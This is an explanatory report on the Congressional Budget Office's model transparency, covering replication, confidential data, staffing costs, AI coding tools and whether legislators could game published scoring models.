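If higher tariffs reduce imports, the government loses the duty it used to collect on those imports, and the model subtracts that loss. CBO's analysts then make adjustments outside the model to turn its output into a budget projection. They account for tariffs that start partway through a year, goods already at sea that escape the new rate, and importers who may pay up to 45 days after their goods clear customs. They also subtract an offset for lower income and payroll tax receipts, because businesses that pay more in tariffs have less profit and pay less in wages.

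For its main projections, CBO also uses other models to estimate how tariffs affect prices, investment and the size of the economy. In November 2025 it projected that the tariff increases since January would reduce total deficits by $3 trillion through 2035. In March 2026, after the tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law had ended, it projected that the end of those tariffs would add $2 trillion to total deficits through 2036. Both figures include interest on the debt, which the tariff model does not calculate.

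To reproduce the $3 trillion estimate, an outsider would need the exact rate that CBO's analysts assigned to every product from every country in mid-November 2025. Copying rates from a presidential order would not be enough. Some goods from Mexico and Canada enter duty-free under a trade agreement, the deal with the European Union caps the total rate on certain products, and some tariffs apply only to the value of the steel or aluminium inside a product. Analysts have to decide how much trade falls under each rule. The outsider would then need to repeat the timing adjustments and run the economic models.

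CBO describes these steps in words, and it published a separate explanation of the tax offset in 2022. A determined economist could probably get somewhere near $3 trillion, but one who got $2.6 trillion could not tell whether the missing $400 billion came from the tariff rates, the delays or the wider economy. The newsletter Liberty Lens makes the same criticism of the February release as a whole. It calls the release real progress, but says that people still cannot follow an estimate from the published parts to the final score.

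### What outsiders can reproduce

Some repositories allow full replication. CBO told members in January 2026 that users can reproduce the central estimates in a 2019 report on financial regulation, the regular evaluations of its past accuracy, and its projections of private health insurance premiums. The financial regulation report estimated the effects of three policies that CBO made up as illustrations. The accuracy evaluations compare old projections with what happened. Of the three, CBO uses only the premium model in current estimates of legislation.

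Topiwala and Hopkins (2026) describe the model in *Premium Growth Model Annual Report*. Its main part is a regression, a formula fitted to past data, in this case 25 years of spending per privately insured person. It predicts each year's growth in spending, adjusted for medical inflation, from the previous year's growth and the rise in people's after-tax income over six years. The analysts leave out the years before 1999, when health maintenance organisations first spread and then provoked a backlash, because they think that period is a poor guide to the next decade. They also smooth out the swings of the pandemic. A smaller regression fills in the most recent years, for which only surveys of premiums are available.

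The analysts then adjust the results by hand. For the winter 2026 projections, they added 2 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 1.5 points in each of the next two years. They had looked at premiums for federal employees and interviewed insurers, actuaries and employers, who expected costly cancer and weight-loss drugs to keep pushing premiums up. Surveys, however, suggested steady growth in 2025. Topiwala and Hopkins say the team chose the adjustments so that projected growth would be high but declining between 2025 and 2027.

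These three numbers raise projected spending per person by about 5 percent by 2026, and the effect carries forward because each year's growth depends partly on the previous year's. An outsider with the code can reproduce the projection exactly, including the adjustments, but cannot repeat the interviews and might reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from them. CBO has written down how large its adjustments are and why it made them, so critics can dispute the specific choices.

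The report on the premium model also comes close to the change log that critics want. It separates the effects of new data, a new economic forecast, re-estimated coefficients, a changed formula and changed adjustments. Projected spending per person in 2035 rose by $336 from one baseline to the next. New survey data reduced it by $104, so the economic forecast and the hand adjustments together must have added about $440. A member of Congress who suspected CBO of rewriting the model after an awkward vote could see from the report that the formula had not changed.

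Replication also depends on software versions. CBO tells users of its capital tax model to install the same versions of Python and all supporting packages that its analysts used, and provides a file that lists them. Without such a list, someone who runs identical code years later can get an error or a slightly different number.

The premium model produces a growth rate, not a score. CBO's analysts put that rate into HISIM2, the health insurance model whose code is public only in segments, and JCT's staff also use a version of it. Outsiders can therefore check one important input to a health bill's score but can't reproduce the score.

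### What outsiders have done with open models

The best-known reuse of CBO's code involves the capital tax model. This model estimates the effective tax rate on a new investment, which is the share of the return that federal taxes take after deductions for the cost of the equipment. After the 2025 hearing, Representative Smucker told CBO that the Budget Lab at Yale had used the code for further research and had created an open-source model of the revenue effects of policy changes. He asked why all of CBO's work couldn't be like this. CBO cited its usual constraints, confidential data and staff time, and did not dispute the example.

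If Smucker's account is right, the Yale researchers took one CBO component and built a tool that other people can use to study proposals CBO may never score, which is more useful than confirming CBO's numbers. Even a component that falls far short of a complete score can save another research group months of work, a benefit that bills to require replication do not address well.

Congress has begun to benefit from open models as well. CRS uses the Yale and Policy Simulation Library models to help congressional offices compare tax ideas before an official estimate is available. To see how far to trust them, CRS compared the two with JCT's published estimates of what existing tax provisions cost. Apart from the capital gains figures discussed earlier, the 2026 results were:

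| Provision | Yale | Policy Simulation Library | JCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child tax credit | $135.9 billion | $142.5 billion | $128.4 billion |
| Earned income tax credit | $71.6 billion | $73.6 billion | $67.2 billion |
| Deduction for pass-through businesses | $70.1 billion | $62.0 billion | $76.4 billion |
| Deduction for state and local taxes | $60.0 billion | $55.5 billion | $59.5 billion |
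| Tax on net investment income (revenue raised) | $57.3 billion | $75.7 billion | $61.4 billion |

The Yale figures are all within about 8 percent of JCT's. The other model's figures differ by more, as much as 23 percent for the investment income tax. Both models are accurate enough to show whether a proposal would cost $60 billion or $600 billion, but not to decide whether it meets a budget rule when the answer depends on the last billion. CRS expects the open models to come closest to JCT on changes to tax rates and income thresholds. They are less reliable for provisions that depend on details missing from the 2015 sample of tax returns, such as the finances of small businesses.

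Reading Yale's code helped CRS confirm that the model assumes employers pass their payroll tax on to workers. CRS notes that JCT and CBO make a similar assumption. On the proposal to remove the Social Security earnings cap, the Yale model therefore follows official practice more closely than its rival does. CRS also records the exact version of each program it ran, so anyone with the same tax file can repeat the work.

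People without the tax file can run the Policy Simulation Library model on a public household survey without restrictions, but the estimates are somewhat less accurate. CRS warns that they differ from estimates made with the tax file and recommends this approach only for learning how the tax rules work.

Large bills are harder to re-estimate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that the House version of the reconciliation bill would add about $2.8 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest. The official figure was $2.4 trillion, and the $0.4 trillion gap is more than most bills cost in full. To find the source of the gap, someone would have to compare the models provision by provision, as CRS did with its two models, and nobody outside JCT can do that with JCT's model.

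CBO later explained part of its work on the act. *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) describes how analysts identified the ways each provision would affect the economy and translated them into inputs for CBO's models. The paper came out on February 20, 2026, more than seven months after the president signed the act. That was too late to inform members' votes on the act, though the paper could inform the next debate.

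### Openness at JCT and abroad

JCT's staff publish their estimates and general descriptions of their methods, but not the code of the models that produce official scores. CBO's releases do not supply the missing code, because CBO relies on JCT even for the tax options in its own reports.

In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the equations of the large economic model it shares with the Treasury. But most estimates for individual tax and benefit measures start in the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, whose staff run their own models on their own records. OBR officials question the departments' work and decide whether to endorse the result. The government publishes a short account of how it costed each measure, but the departments don't release their detailed models, so outsiders can't rerun a costing.

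But the OBR does rate the uncertainty of the costings, from low to very high. CBO said in 2018 that it had examined this approach, but it had not adopted a similar one by the time Smucker asked about confidence ratings after the 2025 hearing.

The Dutch equivalent, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), also costs political parties' election manifestos. It runs its own models and publishes long technical descriptions that an economist could use to build similar ones. But CPB's model of how households respond to taxes and benefits uses individual records from the national statistics office, which outsiders need permission to see. For many tax measures, the Dutch finance ministry makes the initial estimate and CPB checks it, so some of the calculations stay in the ministry, as they do in Britain.

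## Why does confidential data keep some budget models closed?

Like the Dutch household model, many of the Congressional Budget Office's models use records that outsiders are not allowed to see. In January 2026 the office told members of Congress that, for some models, publishing the code alone would let readers work out the confidential inputs.

The fullest account of what the agency holds is in CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021). Its restricted data, meaning data that law or contract forbids it to disclose, include the following:

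| Restricted data | Where CBO gets them | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | The Social Security Administration and JCT | CBO may use the Social Security files only for long-term models of Social Security and Medicare. JCT's chief of staff decides which CBO employees may inspect returns, and they see no names. |
| Answers to Census surveys | The Census Bureau | Analysts swear to use them only for statistics, and must document how each project could benefit the bureau. |
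| Medicare and Medicaid claims | A contractor of the federal health agency | Federal privacy law protects patients. |
| Rebates on prescription drugs | The federal health agency | The files contain business secrets of drug makers and insurers. |
| Applications for student aid | The Department of Education | The department reviews results before CBO may publish them or use them in a model. |

The 1974 budget law requires CBO to keep each file as confidential as the agency that supplied it must. CBO's staff face the same penalties for a leak as that agency's employees. Written data-use agreements set details such as which analysts may open a file and sometimes which topics they may study with it. Some agreements require a safe for paper copies, or a computer that never connects to the internet. Analysts who link two restricted files, such as survey answers and tax records, must follow both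 sets of rules.

An agency can also refuse access to data for reasons other than the law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics turned down one project that would have used linked data because it had promised survey respondents strict confidentiality and worried that the research would look bad.

CBO had more than 20 of these agreements in 2021. Each one took CBO's staff 5 to 60 hours, and the wait for a signature ranged from less than a month to five years. CBO therefore uses restricted data more often in models that it runs year after year than in work with a short deadline. Confidentiality is a good explanation for a closed model of Medicare but a poor one for a closed spreadsheet that an analyst built in a week for a minor bill, unless the spreadsheet uses numbers from one of the larger models.

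### What Congress changed in 2024

The budget law used to require federal agencies to give CBO whatever it needed, except material "the disclosure of which would be a violation of law". Agency lawyers could read that exception as covering almost anything confidential, even though CBO would have to keep it confidential too. According to the House Budget Committee, one agreement with the Social Security Administration took more than a year to negotiate. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted to help CBO study flood insurance but doubted they had the authority to share the data.

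The U.S. Congress's *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024) removed the exception. Agencies must now supply the material "with or without written agreement", provided that CBO keeps it as confidential as the law requires the agencies to. Later laws can narrow this power only by referring to it specifically. The House Budget Committee's report on the bill, also titled *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024), records that the committee approved it 30 to 0. President Biden signed it on September 30 on the understanding, set out in his *Statement from the President on H.R. 7032* (2024), that agencies could still negotiate written agreements. Two days later he signed a companion law that lets agencies give CBO a person's records without that person's consent, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office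 Data Access Act"* (2024).

Both laws make it easier for CBO to obtain confidential records, but neither lets it publish more than before. Its models may therefore come to depend more on data that outsiders can't see.

Tax data remain a problem even for CBO. For many years the Department of Education gave CBO data on the incomes of student borrowers. In summer 2024 the department began getting some of those data directly from the tax authority, which made them federal tax information that CBO has no authority to receive. In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, Swagel (2026) warned that the change would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid from spring 2026, and asked Congress to amend the tax code.

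### Recovering a secret rebate

CBO argues for withholding code as well as data because readers could sometimes reverse-engineer confidential inputs. The method would be the same as the one that recovers the 60 percent take-up rate behind the $500 payment. CBO gave no example, but drug rebates illustrate the risk. A drug's list price is generally public, but the rebate its manufacturer pays back to an insurer or a government programme is not. If the rebate became known, other buyers could demand the same one.

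Suppose a model calculates a programme's spending on one drug as

cost = (list price − rebate) × units

Suppose the list price is $100, the programme buys 100 million units, and CBO publishes a cost of $8 billion. Dividing $8 billion by 100 million gives a net price of $80 per unit, so the rebate is $20. Keeping the data file confidential doesn't protect the rebate, because a reader can calculate it without the file.

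Withholding the code doesn't help much either, because anyone could guess a formula this obvious and calculate the rebate from the published $8 billion. The code matters more when the model contains a step that readers would not guess. Suppose the analysts first remove 10 percent of the units because another programme pays for them. The calculation then uses 90 million units, and the true rebate is about $11. Readers could work that out from the code, but without it they would still calculate $20.

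The calculation fails when a published figure depends on several secrets. Suppose the $8 billion covers two drugs, each with a list price of $100 and sales of 50 million units. Most readers learn only that the two rebates add up to $40 per unit. But the company that makes one of the drugs knows its own rebate. If that is $10, the company can subtract it and learn that its competitor pays $30. An estimate that doesn't reveal either rebate to the public can therefore still reveal one to a competitor who would profit from knowing it.

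Publishing more results also weakens the protection. Suppose CBO projects that next year the programme will buy 60 million units of the first drug and 40 million of the second, at a total cost of $8.2 billion, with the same list prices and rebates. If a and b are the two rebates in dollars, a reader can write down the total rebates for each year, in millions of dollars:

50a + 50b = 2,000

60a + 40b = 1,800

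The only solution is a = 10 and b = 30. Since CBO's estimates usually cover ten years, a reader could recover several secret inputs this way if they stayed constant. If the rebates changed every year, each new equation would add new unknowns, and the reader could never solve for them.

Rounding helps if it is coarse enough. In the one-drug example, where the model uses all 100 million units, it has these effects:

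| CBO rounds the cost to the nearest | The reader can place the rebate between |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $19.995 and $20.005 |
| $100 million | $19.50 and $20.50 |
| $1 billion | $15 and $25 |

Official estimates are often rounded to the nearest million, like the $69.765 billion saving from ending insurance credits for some immigrants. Rounding at that level would protect nothing here. Rounding protects more when a reader has to work out several confidential numbers, because the errors compound. If CBO rounded both yearly totals for the two drugs to the nearest $100 million, the first drug's rebate could be anything from $5.50 to $14.50.

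Large models of individual taxpayers are much harder to reverse. They add up results for thousands of returns, so no published total could reveal what one of those taxpayers earned. But a figure can still reveal confidential data when it covers very few people or firms, such as the tax paid by oil refineries in a state that has only one.

CBO's argument is therefore convincing for models with a few commercially valuable inputs, but much less so for models that add up very large numbers of records. The agency has not said which of its closed models fall into the first group. For the rest, it could publish the code with any confidential values removed, as it already does with some of its data-cleaning code.

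The U.S. House version of the Show Your Work Act has an exception for secret data in its clause on replicating each estimate, but not in its separate clause on publishing models. Read literally, the bill would require CBO to publish a drug-pricing model even if readers could use it to calculate a rebate that another law forbids CBO to disclose.

### Describing data instead of releasing them

When CBO is not allowed to release a file, the bill would instead require it to list every variable in the file, publish descriptive statistics for each one, cite the law that forbids disclosure, and say how to contact whoever has unrestricted access. The statistics would include averages, standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around the average), the number of observations, and correlations between variables.

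For some simple models, those statistics are enough to reproduce the result exactly. If a model multiplies a price by a quantity for each drug and adds up the answers, the total is

number of drugs × (average price × average quantity + correlation × SD of price × SD of quantity)

where SD is the standard deviation. In the second year of the two-drug example, the net prices are $90 and $70, and sales are 60 million and 40 million units. The averages are $80 and 50 million, the standard deviations are $10 and 10 million, and the correlation is 1. The formula gives 2 × (80 × 50 + 1 × 10 × 10) = 8,200, or $8.2 billion. An outsider could confirm the published cost without ever seeing either price.

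The same statistics also reveal both prices. Two numbers with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 can only be 70 and 90, and the correlation shows that the better-selling drug has the higher price. With thousands of drugs, the formula would still reproduce the total, but the statistics would no longer identify any single price.

But most of the important budget models aren't simple sums, because tax brackets and eligibility rules depend on whether someone is above or below a cut-off. Averages don't show how many people are on each side. Suppose a bill pays $500 to anyone with an income under $40,000, and everyone who qualifies claims it. The two invented populations below each have 2 million people, an average income of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000.

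| Incomes in the population | People who qualify | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half at $30,000, half at $70,000 | 1 million | $500 million |
| One-eighth at $10,000, three-quarters at $50,000, one-eighth at $90,000 | 250,000 | $125 million |

An outsider with only the bill's statistics could not tell these populations apart, or know whether the right score was $125 million or $500 million. For this bill, CBO would have to publish the share of people with incomes under $40,000, and for a bill with a different cut-off it would have to publish a different number.

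Each additional statistic gives readers another way to work out confidential information. If ten firms have an average profit of $5 million, and the average rises to $6 million when an eleventh firm joins the file, the new firm made $16 million. Readers can also combine a published table with other information. In CBO's example, researchers link a survey response to data on local economic conditions, and the results they publish could help someone infer where the respondent lives.

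The laws on tax and Census data restrict the publication of statistics that could identify a person or a firm. The Show Your Work Act would require CBO to publish statistics only where those laws allow it. In the two-drug case, CBO would presumably publish no statistics, and outsiders would get only the names of the variables, a legal citation and someone to contact.

Of the four substitutes, only that contact could lead to full replication of a complicated model, because a researcher who obtained the original file could run the original code on it. Getting the file would be slow. In 2021, CBO's own analysts went through the same process as academic researchers and had to wait at least four months for the Census Bureau to approve each project with linked data. Congress will often have voted before a researcher gets access. In its 2026 answers, CBO suggested that lawmakers could help by making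 more data, such as tax data, accessible to independent researchers.

### Test files and synthetic records

Matt Jensen, an advocate of open-source policy models, proposed another substitute in *National Affairs* in 2018. He wanted the scorekeepers to publish enough information for outsiders to build a test dataset and run the code on it from start to finish. A test dataset has the same columns as the confidential file, but its rows describe invented people.

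This is a good way to find programming mistakes. In the first section's example of a $500 payment, a programmer counted households instead of people. A test file with ten eligible people in six households would expose the mistake. With 60 percent take-up, the correct cost is $3,000, but the faulty code would report $1,800. The file would miss mistakes that occur only with unusual records, such as one with a negative income, unless its designer thought to include them.

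A test file cannot confirm the published score, because the correct code gives $3,000 for ten invented people whether 2 million or 3 million real people are eligible. If CBO ran its internal program on the same file and published the output, outsiders could also see whether the posted code behaved like the code its analysts use, but they still could not check the estimate.

A more ambitious option is a synthetic dataset, in which statisticians generate artificial records that imitate patterns in the real ones, so that a model run on them gives roughly the right answer. The Census Bureau has adopted a similar method, which CBO described in 2021. The bureau adds random noise to its tables to limit the chance that anyone could identify a person, then creates individual records that match the altered tables. More noise protects people better but makes the data less accurate. CBO expected wider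 use of such methods to reduce the quality of the public data it relies on.

An outsider using synthetic records might get $580 million where the official score was $600 million. The close match would be reassuring, but the outsider couldn't tell whether the difference came from the noise or from a small error in the official estimate. The records also reproduce only the patterns that the statisticians chose to preserve. If they matched average income but not the number of people with incomes under $40,000, the synthetic file could produce the same fourfold error as in the table above. Statisticians could reduce such errors by preserving more of the real patterns, but this would increase the risk of exposing the people in the original data.

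Neither kind of file addresses CBO's worry about reverse-engineering, because someone trying to work out the $20 rebate needs the real code and published cost, not invented data.

### The 2025 breach

Secrecy also depends on CBO's ability to protect its computers. On November 6, 2025, CBO confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems. Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025) reported that the network held private communications between lawmakers, their staff and CBO officials. According to The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack*, House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington blamed a "complex foreign actor", but CBO did not confirm that.

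Swagel told the committee on November 18 that the intruders had reached some of CBO's email and that the agency had seen no further unauthorised access. The Record's *CBO director testifies that hackers have been expelled from email systems* (2025) adds that members of Congress were reportedly wary of contacting CBO in the week after the attack.

CBO has not said that the hackers took tax returns, health claims or other agencies' data. Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* (2025), from a group that promotes the use of data in policymaking, called for a full account of what the breach exposed, including any data from other agencies. It also noted that Congress had widened CBO's access to such data only a year earlier. In March 2026 Swagel still described the breach as affecting only some of CBO's email.

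The breach is therefore evidence that a small scorekeeper attracts capable attackers and can't always keep them out, but not that restricted data leaked. The strictest data agreements may have helped, since an intruder in the email system can't use the network to reach a computer that isn't connected to it.

Protecting data is also expensive. Even before the attack, CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* said that much of the agency's cybersecurity spending was needed to keep its access to data. For fiscal year 2026, CBO expects to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity, nearly a tenth of its budget. Congress provided an extra $2.75 million, but Swagel said the agency would still have to shrink from 274 positions to about 268 to absorb its higher costs.

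CBO can avoid some of this risk by leaving records with the agency that owns them and logging in to that agency's computers. The owner then pays for the security, and CBO has no copy to lose. But CBO must also keep unpublished bills secret, and an agency that can watch the analysts' work might be able to tell what Congress is planning.

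## Does publishing models slow the estimates down?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cites the time it would take to publish them as its reason for keeping some models closed even though their inputs are all public and there is no confidential data to protect. In its January 2026 answers to members of Congress, CBO said that preparing code so that outsiders can reproduce a result takes significant time and expertise, and that the analysts who would do this work also answer Congress's requests. It gave no estimate in hours or dollars. How much the work would delay a budget estimate depends on the model and the deadline.

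### Getting a model ready for outsiders

Analysts usually write a model for the few colleagues who will use it. Suppose a CBO analyst has written a short program to estimate the cost of the $500 payment from the first section. The program reads a survey file from a folder on the agency's network, still contains two abandoned methods of estimating take-up, and multiplies the result by 0.97 for a reason only its author remembers. It gives the right answer, but an outsider who downloaded it couldn't run it.

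To publish the program, the analyst first has to save the exact version that produced the score and the cut-off date for its data. In scoring the provision of the 2025 reconciliation act that ended insurance credits for some immigrants, CBO counted court rulings and administrative actions only up to April 10, 2025, to keep its estimates of successive versions of the bill consistent. Someone who reran the model with later information would get a different number.

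Next, the analyst cleans the code by deleting the abandoned methods, replacing the network address with one that works elsewhere, and explaining the 0.97.

Leaving out the data file may not remove all the restricted data, because confidential figures can also appear in comments, saved results or the code itself. Git, the software that GitHub is built around, keeps earlier versions of each file, so readers may still find a number that the analyst has deleted. The simplest remedy is to publish a fresh copy without the history, but readers then lose the log of changes that critics have asked for.

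The analyst then documents where each input came from and which inputs are judgements. Finally, a colleague who didn't write the program runs it on another computer. If the result is $590 million instead of $600 million, someone has to find out why. This test also helps CBO, because it can catch a mistake before Congress relies on the number.

This work might take a day for a spreadsheet and months for a model of the whole health insurance market. Analysts also have to repeat much of it whenever the model changes, or the public code will soon stop matching the Congressional Budget Office's numbers. Updates can be quick once a model is public, judging by dates that CBO published in April 2026. CBO posted new code for its model of insurance premiums on February 6, five days before the budget projections that used the model, and updated code for its forecast of business investment on February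 25.

The Show Your Work Act would require this for every cost estimate. If the preparation took an average of two working days per estimate, it would have occupied about seven people full time for the 779 estimates of 2025. At five days each, it would have occupied about 18. CBO's recent budget requests sought funding for a staff of 285, about 15 more people than it has. The two-day and five-day figures are invented, but they show why CBO objects to a mandate without funding.

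### Draft bills and deadlines

Estimates are hardest to publish when the bill is still changing. According to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the most common request from individual members is for a preliminary estimate of how a bill or tentative proposal would affect mandatory spending (spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations). If there is time, analysts usually answer by phone or email.

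Suppose a committee will vote on the $500 payment on Thursday. On Monday the sponsor's draft covers people with incomes under $40,000. On Tuesday the sponsor raises the limit to $50,000, and on Wednesday restricts the payment to parents. Each time, an analyst can change a line or two and send a new figure within an hour. If preparing each version for outsiders takes a full day, the sponsor will go into Thursday's vote with a well-documented estimate of an outdated draft.

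Publication could also reveal a confidential draft. For example, a line of code that tests for incomes under $50,000 would show readers what the sponsor was considering. The Act's replication clause covers cost estimates, so informal advice on drafts would presumably be exempt. But the same analysts would also have to prepare the code for the formal estimates.

Even publishing preliminary numbers is difficult. The law requires a cost estimate only after a committee has approved a bill, so some committee members may vote without seeing figures that their colleagues have. Representative Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether CBO could publish a preliminary estimate before the committee met. CBO replied that it would need more time and resources to prepare the information for publication. Its early figures are sometimes piecemeal or cover a range of options, and may not match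 the bill as introduced. If analysts don't have time to prepare these figures for publication, they won't have time to prepare their code either.

Preparing code for publication is much less of a burden when the analysis itself is slow. In January 2026 CBO said it expected to have a range of estimates by late spring for a bill on how Medicare pays for certain drugs. After months of work, another week of preparing code would make little difference. Large reconciliation bills are harder because they require complicated models and their text keeps changing. CBO says it now spends more time on drafts than it used to, and that Congress more often asks it to score bills heading for a vote without going through a committee.

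### A growing queue

CBO has about 270 staff, less than half as many as the Congressional Research Service and less than a tenth as many as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It receives more requests than it can meet. At the end of December 2025 it was preparing 270 cost estimates, nearly all for bills that committees had approved (CBO, January 2026). Its next report gave the number as 282 (CBO, April 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026), citing CBO's latest quarterly report, puts it at 395 on September 30.

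| Quarter | Estimates published | Estimates pending at the end | New work implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 166 | 270 | – |
| January to March 2026 | 263 | 282 | 275 |
| April to June 2026 | 248 | 353 | 319 |
| July to September 2026 | 314 | 395 | 356 |

The last column adds the growth in the queue to the number of estimates published. It is approximate because it doesn't count bills that left the queue without an estimate.

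The queue grew because work arrived faster. CBO's output rose too, to 825 estimates in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At its summer pace, the agency would need about 16 weeks to clear the queue even if no new bills arrived. Waiting times vary widely. CBO published its estimate for an electricity grid bill 13 days after the committee acted, but took four months for a bill on lawsuits over stone slab products. A bill on carrying concealed guns appears in all four quarterly lists, which span nine months.

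In the first quarter of 2026, CBO posted 16 new code repositories and published 97 more estimates than in the quarter before, which gives little support to the idea that publishing code has slowed the estimates. The comparison is rough because the earlier quarter included a government shutdown. CBO might also have published even more estimates if it had posted no code.

In 2025, according to Swagel, the reverse happened and the reconciliation act delayed the release of models. The law gives priority to the needs of the Budget Committees and several other committees, so analysts put off publishing code when they are busy. Similarly, CBO leaves the uncertainty in its cost estimates unquantified to avoid delaying them.

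A legal duty to publish code would change those priorities. If CBO had to release the code for every estimate, it could not legally put off that work in a busy month, so the estimates might have to wait. Because CBO chose which models to release and when, its experience in early 2026 is weak evidence of how much the Show Your Work Act would slow estimates down.

### What the extra staff delivered

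The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has previously asked for more staff to solve this problem. In 2018 it had 235 employees and planned to hire 20 more by 2021 to respond faster to Congress and be more transparent. *CBO's Budget Request*, from the National Taxpayers Union, reports that an $800,000 budget increase for 2019 allowed CBO to hire 14 people, and that the agency asked for another $300,000 to hire six more in 2020. Keith Hall, then the director, planned to recruit analysts with overlapping skills, including expertise in busy areas such as immigration, transport and health care.

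CBO's staff has since grown by about 35, well beyond the 2018 plan, but the agency was slow to become more open. Its GitHub page still had only six repositories in mid-2025.

The extra staff may have done more for the estimates. CBO completed 947 estimates in 2018, according to NTU. If it keeps up the pace of the first nine months, it will publish about 1,100 in 2026, also the second year of a Congress. That is about 16 percent more estimates from a staff 15 percent larger. A minor railway bill and a trillion-dollar act each add one to this simple count, so it can't show whether analysts became more productive. It does suggest that when CBO hires people for both purposes, much of their time goes to Congress's requests.

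The February 2026 releases came when money was getting tighter and CBO expected its staff to shrink that year. Members had pressed Swagel about the missing models at the November hearing, and that political pressure probably mattered more than the budget, although analysts may have prepared some of the code earlier.

### The critics' replies

Critics answer that CBO released little even in years without a huge reconciliation bill. The record supports them, since the reconciliation act can't explain why CBO had posted only four repositories by late 2023. CBO could reply that it has no quiet years, because it was already warning in 2018 that requests would far exceed what it could produce. If so, waiting for a quiet year won't get its models published.

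Another reply is that published models take less work to maintain. An analyst who inherits well-documented code doesn't have to decipher a former colleague's program or write a new one. This is plausible, particularly for models that CBO uses every year, but no one has measured the saving at CBO. The quick updates of February 2026 are encouraging, but CBO didn't say how many hours they took or how many they would have taken if the models had been private.

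Critics also expect publishing models to reduce repeat requests. Congressional staff often make a small change to a bill and ask for another estimate, and they might ask less often if they could run the model themselves. Nobody has published a count of such requests before and after a release. CBO has offered a simplified tool for projecting discretionary spending, but it would not help with members' most common request, which concerns mandatory spending. Published code could also create work if people write to CBO with questions about it.

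So the evidence is good for the complaint about the past and weak for the predicted savings.

### Ways to limit the work

Congress could require full replication only for regular reports and the largest bills. Regular reports are a good place to start because CBO knows months ahead when they are due, and analysts can reuse most of the code the next year. The premium model shows that this is possible.

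House rules already require CBO and JCT to analyse a bill's effect on the whole economy if its gross budget effect exceeds 0.25 percent of GDP in any year. Some critics have proposed a replication requirement that would start at 0.1 percent, or about $30 billion with US GDP a little over $30 trillion, and extend to smaller bills as CBO posts more models. The proposed test also uses gross effects, so it would cover a bill that spends $40 billion in a year and raises taxes by the same amount, even though the bill leaves the deficit unchanged.

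This threshold would exempt nearly every bill. Even the Biden administration's preschool plan would probably fall below it, since the plan's cost of $109 billion over ten years averages about $11 billion a year. Raising the top income tax rate to 39.6 percent would qualify because it would bring in about $46 billion a year. But JCT would have made that estimate, so a rule that covered only CBO would not make the model public. The bills above the threshold are also the ones that depend most on large models and restricted data, so a threshold would keep the number of releases manageable but would not make each release easier.

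Another compromise is to publish the details after the vote. CBO plans to do this for annual appropriation bills. It told Representative Andrew Clyde that it would post its detailed reports on the 2026 bills soon after they became law. Until now it has given such reports mainly to the staff of the Appropriations and Budget Committees and to other congressional staff who ask.

Delaying publication protects analysts' time during negotiations, and the code can still inform the next bill that relies on the same model, but it can't help members decide how to vote on the current one. A better rule would set a deadline counted from the date of the estimate. CBO published its estimate of the House-passed reconciliation bill on June 4, 2025, and the Senate voted on July 1. A three-week deadline would have given senators the code for that estimate six days before they voted. It would also have fallen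 in some of CBO's busiest weeks, so CBO would need extra staff to meet it.

CBO has suggested that Congress provide dedicated funding for transparency. That makes more sense than another general increase, given what happened after 2018. CBO has no transparency team, and almost all of its staff spend some time on transparency. Its 2020 budget request included $48.7 million for personnel, or roughly $190,000 for each of about 255 people. At that rate, a team of five would have cost about $1 million, or 2 percent of the agency's budget. The team could clean and test code while the analysts moved on to the next bill. It would still need some of the analysts' time, because only the analyst who wrote a program can explain choices such as multiplying by 0.97.

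### Using AI to prepare the code

AI tools could reduce the cost of all these options. CBO formed a working group on AI in April 2023, let staff experiment with ChatGPT that summer, and began evaluating the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in November. All staff now have access to two secure AI platforms, which they use for tasks such as writing code and documentation and summarising draft bills.

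Much of the work of preparing a model for outsiders is coding and documentation, so any cost estimate based on how long it took in 2018 is probably too high. CBO called the results of its early trials positive, but it has not published a figure for the time saved or credited the tools with the 2026 releases. People would still have to decide whether a file contains restricted data and supply any reasons nobody wrote down.

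Grothman and another Republican, Addison McDowell of North Carolina, asked about something more ambitious, an AI system trained on CBO's data and models that would give congressional offices informal estimates. Such a system could help most with draft bills, since a sponsor could test a new income limit without waiting for an analyst. CBO said in January 2026 that it had not yet considered building one. It would need engineers and cybersecurity experts, and safeguards to stop the system from disclosing confidential data. CBO offered to prepare a plan and a budget if Congress wanted it to go ahead.

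## Would people game a published model?

If a congressional office could run CBO's models, it could keep rewording a bill until it got the score it wanted. Opponents of publishing official models often raise this objection, and not only about budgets. The worry is reasonable, but gaming a model works only under certain conditions.

Suppose CBO publishes the model it uses to score the invented bill, which pays $500 to eligible people who apply. The model sets take-up at 60 percent for benefits with an online application but 40 percent for those with a paper form, because fewer people claimed from older programmes that used paper. The sponsor sees this and adds a paper form to the bill, and the score falls from $600 million to $400 million. But the sponsor knows that tax preparers will fill in the form for their customers, so 60 percent of eligible people will still apply and the bill will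 still cost $600 million.

To do this, the sponsor has to know the rule and be able to change what it measures without changing the real cost. The lower score has to be worth the effort. CBO's analysts also have to keep using the 40 percent figure after reading the bill. If they think of the tax preparers and raise take-up back to 60 percent, the sponsor gains nothing.

Other changes lower the score because they lower the cost. Suppose the sponsor learns from the model that a quarter of the eligible people have high incomes, and excludes them. The score and the cost both fall to $450 million. One purpose of a cost estimate is to help legislators make changes like this.

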